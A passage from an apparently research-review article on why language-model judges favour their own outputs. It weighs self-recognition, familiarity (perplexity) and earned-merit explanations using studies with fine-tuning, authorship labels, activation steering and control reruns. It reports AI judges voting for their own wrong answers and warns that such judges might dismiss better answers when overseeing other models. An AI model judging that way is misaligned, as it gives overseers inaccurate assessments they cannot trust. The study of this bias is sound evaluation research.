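| No fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A model's preference for its own text increases almost linearly with its ability to recognise that text. After GPT-3.5 was trained on 500 examples from CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score on XSUM, a different dataset, also rose from 0.54 to 0.76, and its preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.79.

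The unrelated tasks checked whether fine-tuning of any kind makes a model favour itself. It does not, since training on length made GPT-3.5 favour its own summaries much less. But its recognition score fell too, so this model fits the same trend as the others, with weaker self-recognition accompanying weaker self-preference.

The researchers also considered whether the cause could run the other way, with models recognising their own summaries because those summaries are better, in which case the preference would be deserved. They had judges compare the fine-tuned models' summaries with the original models'. After the researchers excluded some training runs that had damaged the model's writing, the fine-tuned models' summaries got an average preference of 0.46, so the training had not made them better.

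However, the straight-line relationship between recognition and preference may have a simpler explanation, because the prompts used to measure them are almost identical. Both tell the model that its role is to help compare summaries, show it an article and two summaries, and ask for "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whatever the question. That would explain why GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 and 0.19 after training on length, if its own summaries tended to be shorter. Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked about quality. Recognition and preference would then rise together even if recognition had no influence on how the model judges quality.

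Llama 2's results also show that the two answers can correlate without recognition. Before fine-tuning, its answers to the two questions about the same pair correlated at 0.73 on XSUM, against 0.41 for GPT-3.5, although Llama 2 recognised its own summaries at about the rate expected by chance. Its results after fine-tuning are hard to interpret because its average recognition score after 500 examples was only 0.45 on XSUM and 0.59 on CNN/DailyMail, which is difficult to reconcile with an accuracy above 90%.

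Panickssery and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if a model recognises its own text by its length, then length is part of how recognition works and not a rival explanation. This is a fair reply to the claim that length is the real cause, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the model tends to answer every question the same way.

The researchers write that their experiments "can only provide evidence towards the causal hypothesis without fully validating it". The evidence suggests that models that are better at recognising their own text prefer it more strongly, but it does not show that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognised that summary. They suggest testing this by paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it. They also studied only news summaries and had no answer key for judging quality.

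### Being told who wrote a text

Another way to test the hypothesis is to tell the judge who wrote each text, sometimes falsely. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. The scores again measure the judge's preference for the summary it actually wrote.

| Judge and dataset | No label | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
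| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so both favoured the summary that carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap made little difference, even though GPT-4's preference for itself was strongest there. GPT-4 may have recognised its own summaries and ignored the false label, or it may have preferred them for reasons unrelated to authorship. Adding labels raised Llama 2's score, but it made no difference whether the labels were true.

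The labels were also the names of real models, so a judge might have been responding to GPT-4's reputation. Chae and colleagues avoided this in 2026 by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They reused their sets of story ingredients, which the ten models had picked from 200 prewritten sentences. Writing style could not reveal which model had chosen a set, but the models' tastes were distinct enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

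For each judge, the researchers made 40 pairs of sets, each with one set chosen by the judge and one by another model. The judge had given the two sets nearly equal scores when they were unlabelled. It then scored each set under both labels on the same seven-point scale.

| Who really chose the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
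| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges scored sets higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's, with an overall difference of 0.43 points. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to the others. Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets labelled as its own 0.28 points higher and barely changed its scores for the others, while GPT-5.5 scored sets labelled as its rivals' 0.34 points lower and barely changed its scores for those labelled as its own. Chae and colleagues then repeated the test with 90 research proposals by the ten models, scored from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

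The true source made no difference in either experiment, but this is weak evidence on whether judges can detect their own work, because the researchers had matched the pairs using each judge's own unlabelled scores. If a judge had recognised and favoured its own set, those scores would already have included the bonus, and the matching would have removed it from the comparison.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) more clearly separated the effect of a label from the effect of the text. Three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, graded the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10. The same document appeared under different filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude". Popov first used four documents he had written himself, then 90 texts by models from the three families.

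| Judge | Bonus for its own family's texts, no label | Bonus for its own family's name on those texts | Bonus for its own family's name on human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | +0.05 |

The first column compares each judge's grades with those predicted from its general strictness and the writer's quality. The other two compare the family's own name with the two rivals' names. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon clearly favoured their own families' texts without any label, and the label added much less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's texts down. The averages also hide large differences between documents. Claude's name raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's grade for one human-written document by 0.75 points and lowered its grade for another by 0.56.

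Popov's labels may have had less effect than Chae and colleagues' because a filename with "ChatGPT" in it does not identify the document as GPT-6.1 Sol's own. Together, the label experiments show that information about authorship can change a judge's scores, but not that judges infer authorship when they aren't told. Most evaluations don't tell them, although in self-refinement the model has this information because it is revising its own draft. In Popov's data, judges' preference without labels was too large for the label effect to explain.

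### A direction for authorship inside Llama 3

Recognition can explain self-preference in an unlabelled evaluation only if the judge can identify its own writing from the text alone. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested a small Meta chat model for this ability, using news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of documents. The model was good at distinguishing its own text from that of humans and other models, but it relied partly on length. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own text from human text, but mostly not from the text of other chat models.

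In a harder test, the researchers showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. They counted how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the matching human text. It did so 52% to 66% of the time on the four datasets, clearly above chance on three. The base model, the same model before chat training, scored about 50% on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned during chat training what its own writing is like. They also checked *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is to a given model. The chat model's own texts usually had lower perplexity than the human ones, so perplexity would have been a useful clue, but the model's answers were barely related to it.

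They then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. They took 290 pairs in which the model had correctly identified both its own text and the human one, and subtracted the average activations for the human texts from those for its own. This gave them a direction in the space of activations that they could add or subtract while the model ran. Adding it at layer 16 as the model answered could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any. Completely removing the direction cut the rate at which the model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it did not make the model say yes more often in an unrelated task. When the researchers added the direction to the activations for one of two texts as the model read them, the model became more likely to pick that text as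 its own.

This is the best evidence that a model has an internal signal for authorship and uses it to answer questions about who wrote a text. But Ackerman and Panickssery did not ask the altered model which text was better, so they did not test whether the signal affects preference. The model may also be detecting the typical voice of a chat assistant, which many other models share, rather than its own writing. The texts that matched the direction most closely were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched its opposite were unpleasant or highly technical.

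Experiments with a larger model support this reading. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written sets of roughly 30 one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 85–88% for its own summaries and near zero for human ones, but it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model. For summaries it had written after being told to write as a pirate, the probability was only 5%. Its answers therefore depended on whether the text sounded like its usual assistant voice rather than on whether it had written the text. A judge that recognised text in this way would favour any model with a similar voice.

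### Models that fail to recognise their own text

Several studies have found no reliable self-recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Each of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions meant to help it recognise its own answers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

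Some models did better than chance, but others did much worse, because most models tended to pick answers from the same strong models. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. When the researchers asked each model which answer it preferred, instead of which one it had written, the overall pattern stayed the same. The researchers concluded that each model was picking the answer it considered best.

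This is a serious problem for the recognition view, because it suggests that models may seem to recognise their own text only because they prefer it. A strong model that picks the best answer will usually pick its own, and so will seem to recognise itself. Panickssery and colleagues checked for reverse causation by testing whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, but they did not test whether the models were answering the authorship question by judging quality. Their results before fine-tuning also fit Davidson and colleagues' explanation. GPT-4, the strongest writer, seemed to recognise itself best, while GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its summaries from GPT-4's.

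*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, and had written a tenth of them. When asked whether they had written each text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always saying no. When asked to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10–11% of the time, which is about chance. On the long texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these families.

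These results are weaker evidence against the recognition view than they first appear. A judge could favour its own style without being able to name itself, and a model's information about model names can be out of date. In one case GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that it had not been released yet. Models can also be biased against claiming a text. GPT-5's reasoning cited uncertainty as grounds for answering no, and GPT-4 showed a similar tendency in Panickssery and colleagues' tests with single summaries, where it gave an average probability of only 4% to having written its own summaries and 20% to having written Llama 2's. A yes-or-no test therefore measures a model's tendency to claim texts as well as its ability to recognise its own.

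Davidson and colleagues' test avoids both problems, because the model has to choose an answer and does not need to know any names. It is also closer to pairwise judging, so its negative result deserves more weight. Most of the clear evidence for recognition comes from comparisons with human text, whereas judges usually compare model outputs.

### Recognition that a model does not report

A model might still detect its own text without saying so. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, no better than guessing. Yet the researchers could predict authorship from the models' activations. When they used these predictions to adjust the activations before the model answered, the average accuracies rose to 83%,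 66% and 88%. However, an outside method had to extract the information about authorship. Any two writing styles may produce different activations, and the model need not use the difference when it judges quality.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a signal that affects a model's behaviour. Five large chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show it.

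Llama 3.1 70B could also report when the researchers had inserted the opening words of its answer, but it used a different mechanism, comparing the inserted words with what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a similar check of text against earlier intentions could explain self-recognition. But this check could hardly help a judge, because a judge normally reads its earlier answer in a new conversation, where it no longer has access to the original intention.

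G. and Lindsey think the two mechanisms may explain some of the conflicting results. A model's confidence when it reads a text is closely related to perplexity, while its explicit answers about authorship depend on something else. If judges' preferences follow that confidence, asking a judge which text it wrote is a poor test of the recognition view, and it is hard to say how recognising a text would differ from finding it familiar.

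## The view that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it

A judge could favour its own text because the wording is close to what it would have produced, without detecting who wrote it. On this view, self-preference is a by-product of a general preference for familiar text. Text written in the same way by another model or a person would get the same advantage.

### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well the text matched these predictions. For a text of $m$ tokens:

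$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose an answer has four tokens and the judge gives each of them a probability of 1/2. The perplexity is 2, as if the judge had faced two equally likely tokens at every step. Replacing one token with a rarer synonym that has a probability of 1/32 raises the perplexity to 4, if the other probabilities stay the same. The meaning hasn't changed, but the text is less familiar to the judge.

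The likelihood-based scorers that Liu, Moosavi and Lin studied in 2023 graded text by the sum of its log probabilities, so they inherently favoured familiar text. A prompted judge doesn't calculate perplexity to reach its verdict, so only experiments can show whether its verdicts still correlate with perplexity.

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it because the model wrote the text by picking tokens to which it gave high probability. Most of those tokens are still likely when the model judges the text, even though the judging prompt differs from the one that produced it. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) found that text a model had written mostly by itself often had the lowest perplexity for that model. Human text generally had higher perplexity, and human drafts edited by the model fell in between.

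Another model's text can be as familiar to a judge as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery measured perplexity for their small Llama 3 chat model on CNN/DailyMail summaries. The model's own summary had lower perplexity than the human one in 80% of pairs and lower than GPT-4's in 65%, but lower than that of Llama 2 13B, an older model from the same family, in only 46%. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's text had lower perplexity than human text even when measured with the much smaller GPT-2. A judge that favours familiar text should therefore tend to favour model-written text in general.

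### The test on Chatbot Arena

Wataoka and colleagues tested this view on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes, using eight of the models in the dataset as judges. GPT-4 had the largest bias, the equal-opportunity difference of 0.52 given earlier. It chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where humans preferred that answer, but chose the other model's answer in only 42.5% of the cases where humans preferred the other model's. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clear biases. The other five judges scored closer to zero, and three of them, all small open models (Dolly, StableLM and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia), scored below zero, which means they were biased against their own answers.

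The researchers then calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair, given the user's question. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and measured how often the judge picked the first answer in each group. Four of the six judges they could test (the two Vicuna models, Koala and the OpenAssistant model) favoured the more familiar answer more strongly than human voters did.

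Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. If a judge favours its own text because it is its own, it should pick its own answer more often than another model's answer with the same advantage in perplexity. In the same four judges, the two rates were similar. Every judge also had lower average perplexity for its own answers than for other models' answers, so a preference for familiar text could produce self-preference even if the judge gave its own work no special treatment.

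This test is the main evidence for the familiarity view, but it leaves out the model with the largest bias, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four judges that treated their own and others' text alike, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had a clear bias to explain. The OpenAssistant model's behaviour is hard to explain by familiarity. It favoured familiar text more than people did, and its own text was more familiar to it, yet it undervalued its own answers.

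To cover stronger models, the researchers had several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models judge the same answers. All of these models' verdicts depended on perplexity more than the human votes did. But the dataset has no human votes on answers written by these models, so the follow-up could not test whether they judged their own text differently from other text.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest two reasons why perplexity might matter. First, text with high perplexity may cover subjects that were rare in the judge's training data and that it handles poorly. This is less convincing for GPT-4, which performs well on many subjects. When the researchers read examples of GPT-4's bias, they mostly found differences in style, such as whether an answer opens with a caveat, and few clear factual errors. Second, they think GPT-4 may decide close cases by how well an answer follows GPT-4's own policies. An answer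 could do that without having especially low perplexity, so this explanation is partly independent of perplexity.

The evidence is also correlational. An answer with low perplexity may be clearer or more conventionally formatted, and the judge may be rewarding those qualities. A later section covers a 2026 test in which Pombal and colleagues compared judges' errors at matched perplexity.

### Familiar summaries and familiar languages

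Two earlier studies had found similar patterns in direct scoring. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared model grades with human grades and found that judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated likely sentences and underrated unlikely ones. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 grade SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems summarise 100 news articles. The summaries were published before GPT-4 existed, so it could not have been favouring its own text. The table gives the average perplexity of the summaries that received each coherence rating.

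| Coherence rating | Summaries rated by GPT-4 | Summaries rated by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

GPT-4's ratings follow perplexity much more closely than the experts' ratings do, except on fluency, where the experts' ratings follow it nearly as closely. Average perplexity falls by 1.44 between texts GPT-4 rated 2 for fluency and those it rated 5, and by 1.32 between texts the experts gave the same ratings. Rewarding predictable wording is reasonable when grading fluency but harder to justify when grading coherence.

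GPT-4 also tended to give higher coherence ratings to summaries of more familiar articles. The average perplexity of the source article fell from 8.32 at a rating of 2 to 6.51 at a rating of 5, while across the experts' ratings it stayed between 7.6 and 7.9. The summariser didn't write the article, so perplexity may partly reflect how well the judge handles the subject. Stureborg and colleagues call the pattern "familiarity bias", after the finding in psychology that people like things more merely because they have met them before. They measured perplexity with text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3 model, so the figures only approximate how familiar the text was to GPT-4.

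Perplexity explains less when the answers are in different languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer, although the prompt told them to ignore language. The researchers checked whether the judges were just picking the answer with lower perplexity. The correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so the difference explained about 9–16% of the variation in preference.

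Something other than perplexity also affects some judges. M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained as a multilingual judge, favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English, even at the same difference in perplexity. Adding language to a statistical model that already included perplexity improved its predictions, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

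However, the perplexity measurements were noisy. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style so that differences in phrasing would not affect the measurements, but they could not check all the rewritten answers by hand. They acknowledge that this noise could make perplexity look less important than it is. None of the comparisons involved the judge's own answers, so the study tests perplexity as an explanation of judges' preferences in general, not of self-preference.

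### Rewording answers to hide who wrote them

If judges favour their own wording, changing the wording should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Five models then judged pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. They started from the view that judges prefer answers they recognise as their own. When the judge's own answer was wrong, they found a correlation of 0.63 between identifying an answer as one's own and preferring it.

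In the first experiment, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then identified their own answers less often and were better at rejecting their own wrong ones. The researchers found the same pattern in four more judges:

| Judge | Rejects its own wrong answer, original | Rejects its own wrong answer, two words changed | Identifies its own answer, original | Identifies its own answer, two words changed |
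|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers with and without the synonyms and saw no difference in quality. The edits also affected a judge more when it had written the edited answer than when it was judging answers from two other models.

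Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition, but familiarity explains it at least as well. A synonym chosen by another model is often a less likely word for the judge, so it raises perplexity, as in the four-token example. The researchers took the idea for the edits from detectors of machine-written text, which rely on small edits changing perplexity most for the model that wrote the text. They did not measure perplexity, so they could not separate the two explanations. Their figures for the four extra judges fit the recognition explanation poorly. Mistral Small improved most, although it rarely identified its own answers even before the edits, which lowered that rate by only about one point.

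In a test on code, preference also changed while recognition stayed about the same. The researchers had another model restyle the judge's faulty programs without changing what the programs did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own programs with GPT-3.5's, it rejected its own wrong program 23% of the time before the restyling and 55% after, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. These percentages probably come from only about 22 pairs, so the evidence is weak.

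The second experiment on the reading questions went against both views. Each judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. This should have made them similarly familiar and harder to tell apart by style, but the judges identified their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that judges choose the answer they agree with once style no longer separates the two, an effect they call "shared belief".

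A defender of the familiarity view could reply that perplexity depends on content as well as style. If a judge would answer B, a sentence arguing for B will be more predictable to it than one arguing for C, even if both are in its own words. This would explain why the preference persisted after paraphrasing, but not why it grew. Paraphrasing may also have made the rival's reasoning less convincing, and the annotators checked only the synonyms.

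Mahbub and Feng then tested whether style could outweigh agreement. They paired the option the judge had chosen with a reason written by its rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct option when they had written the reason for it, so style could outweigh agreement. The two weaker judges became less accurate because they tended to prefer their rival's reasoning. But strong models probably write better reasons than weak ones, so a judge that rewarded the better reason would behave the same way. The researchers did not control for persuasiveness.

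Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both the judge's answer and the competing answer in an "attractive" or a humorous style, so that neither kept the judge's wording. The attractive style cut the excess of self-picks from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The humorous style cut it from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wording therefore seems to explain part of the preference, and the researchers suggest that content may explain some of the rest.

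Some of the preference in the reading task may not have been self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the task with their control responses, the apparent bias disappeared for two of three judges, and for Llama 4 Scout it shrank from 35.3% to 6.5 percentage points.

### Where the two views make different predictions

If judges favour familiar text, the advantage should extend to any text in their style, including text by people, whereas a preference based on self-recognition should benefit only text that they take to be their own. Telling judges who wrote a text should also have little effect if familiarity is the cause, because the wording stays the same.

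Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each medical answer. They expected self-preference to grow, but it fell by about 8%. They describe the bias as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition of the model. The result fits the familiarity view more naturally, although the names might have added nothing because the judges had already recognised their own answers.

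Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether judges' preference for model-written text is stronger when they wrote the text themselves. The paper used data from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77–95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. After allowing for each writer's general appeal and each judge's liking for model text, the models favoured their own descriptions by only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

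The familiarity view predicts this kind of shared preference, since model-written text tends to be familiar to other models too. But Żatuchin did not measure perplexity, and the models may instead have similar standards for a good description. The same analysis found an own-text advantage of about 15 points in a different experiment, where four models chose between a retrieved passage and a model-written one when answering a question. A passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats the answer the model would already give, so, as in the paraphrasing experiment, the model may prefer the passage because it agrees with that answer.

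Chae and colleagues use their story-ingredient experiment to argue against familiarity. Each judge's own sets should have been the most familiar to it, yet the average preference for them fell almost to zero when the researchers left out two undiscriminating judges. Familiarity also can't explain why labels changed the scores of identical sets, although this matters only when a judge receives a label. The argument from unlabelled sets is weaker because the researchers did not measure perplexity, and a set of prewritten sentences can match a model's preferences without containing wording that is predictable to the model.

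The prediction that judges also favour familiar text written by humans is largely untested. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers by models, and Stureborg and colleagues used summaries by automatic systems. A direct test would give a judge human texts of equal quality, some close to its usual style and some far from it, and check whether it favours the closer ones.

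## The view that most measured self-preference is earned or is ordinary judging error

The recognition and familiarity explanations both assume that there is favouritism to explain, but sceptics argue that there is much less of it than the usual measures suggest. A strong model may vote for its own answers because they are better than its rivals'. Merit can't explain votes for its worse answers, but those may be ordinary mistakes, since a model that can't answer a question may also be unable to judge anyone's answer to it.

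### Votes for the better answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with known answers to test whether judges' preference for their own answers was earned. The 11 judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (from MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+).

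Models that answered more questions correctly also voted for themselves more often, as fair judges would. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 on factual questions and 0.77 in programming. Better solvers were also more accurate judges of pairs with exactly one right answer, with correlations of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 in the same three areas. When the strongest models voted for themselves, they usually deserved the vote. The deserved share of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself on MATH500 was 96.57% in the paper's text and 97.3% in its full results. The share was 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+.

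The link between solving and judging is partly built into the test, because every pair includes the judge's own answer. A judge that always picked its own answer would be right whenever that answer was right, so a strong model could score well without reading either answer. A cleaner test would use only other models' answers.

When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, which merit can't explain. The deserved share of its self-preference can still be 97%, because the model rarely got a problem wrong that a rival got right. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret the high rate of harmful self-preference as overconfidence, and warn that strong models overseeing others might dismiss answers better than their own.

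The 86% figure is fragile, however. It averages the judge's rates against seven rivals. Five of those rates were 100%, which suggests that each of those comparisons involved only a handful of problems. The rates against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, were 53.3% and 50.0%. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, they had only 20 examples for this judge on MATH500, and its average probability of voting for itself was 54.1%. The harmful rate also doesn't clearly rise with model strength in every family. On MATH500, it rises from 57.5% for Qwen2.5-3B to 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, but the rates for the four Llama judges are all between 29.5% and 39.4%, with no clear trend by size.

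Qwen2.5-72B's results on MMLU show how much its votes depended on the rival:

| Rival | Votes for itself, all questions | Share of its votes that it deserved, where one answer was right | Votes for itself when it was wrong and the rival right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92.9% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.8% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small | 51.1% | 80.6% | 70.6% |
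| Gemma-2-2B | 48.2% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.4% | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 45.0% | 20.7% |

Against GPT-4o, Qwen rarely voted for itself, and when it did, it was wrong more often than right. So the finding that strong models are mostly right when they vote for themselves depends on their facing weaker rivals. But the last column also supports the sceptics, because a judge that simply favoured its own text should do so against GPT-4o as well, and Qwen usually chose GPT-4o's answer when that was right and its own was wrong. It never chose Llama-3.2-1B's answer in the same situation. Qwen may have been choosing whichever answer looked more competent, which works well except when a weak model happens to be right.

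### Merit without an answer key

Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in open-ended tasks. Their judges compared answers to everyday instructions (AlpacaEval), German-to-English translations, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), with 500 examples of each. Three unrelated models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, supplied the reference judgement.

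QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, provides the clearest case of earned preference. It chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 93.0% of pairs. The three unrelated models chose QwQ's answers in 92.4% of pairs, so QwQ favoured itself by only 0.6 percentage points more than merit would explain. Even Llama chose QwQ's answers over its own in 87.6% of pairs.

Other judges did choose their own answers more often than the answers deserved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model from the same base, chose its own answers in 53.8% of pairs, while the panel chose them in 49.0%. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the deserved rate by 25.6 points and the chat-trained version by only 0.2, so chat training had not introduced the bias there. The researchers also found that each of these two versions gave its own answers more attention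 (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) than the other version gave them. They suggest that this contributes to self-preference, but a model can give an answer more attention without rating it higher.

The result for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to interpret. Haiku changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed in more than 45% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, it chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the panel chose Haiku's answer 88.0% of the time. If the panel's figure covers all the pairs, the gap may come from excluding those on which Haiku was inconsistent. The remaining pairs were probably those with the clearest difference in quality, and a model that usually writes the better answer would win a larger share of these.

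All these results depend on the panel. Roytburg and colleagues found that agreement among its members was 0.60 to 0.68 for each pair of models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to support the result for QwQ, which won by a wide margin, but the panel's own errors or preferences could produce an excess of two or three points.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. GPT-5.5 gave its own sets 5.78 out of 7 and the others 4.92, but Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and the others 4.35. Most judges gave high scores to models that chose good sets, and models that chose weak sets gave even themselves low scores. After the researchers controlled for quality, the average self-preference was close to zero, but the estimates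 varied between judges by roughly half a point, so some judges may favour themselves while others undervalue their own work.

### Votes on questions the judge could not answer

Roytburg and colleagues make the argument from judging error. They compare a judge to a student who couldn't solve an exam problem and now has to pick the right solution from two. The student may guess, or rely on something superficial, such as which solution sounds more confident. If one of the solutions is the student's own and the student wrongly picks it, the mistake looks like a preference for their own work.

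The researchers therefore reran four earlier studies with control responses in place of the judge's own worse answers. These were Panickssery and colleagues' study of news summaries, Mahbub and Feng's study of reading questions, and the two studies described above. The reruns covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared.

The results below come from the rerun. The control rate is the harmful rate minus the difference that the researchers report.

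| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for the control | Difference | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points | 58 |

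Llama-3.1-8B fits the sceptical argument because it voted for wrong answers about a third of the time, whoever had written them. Llama-3.3-70B also voted for many wrong answers from other models, but it voted for its own wrong answers much more often. Ordinary judging error explains about two thirds of that higher rate, leaving 23 percentage points unexplained.

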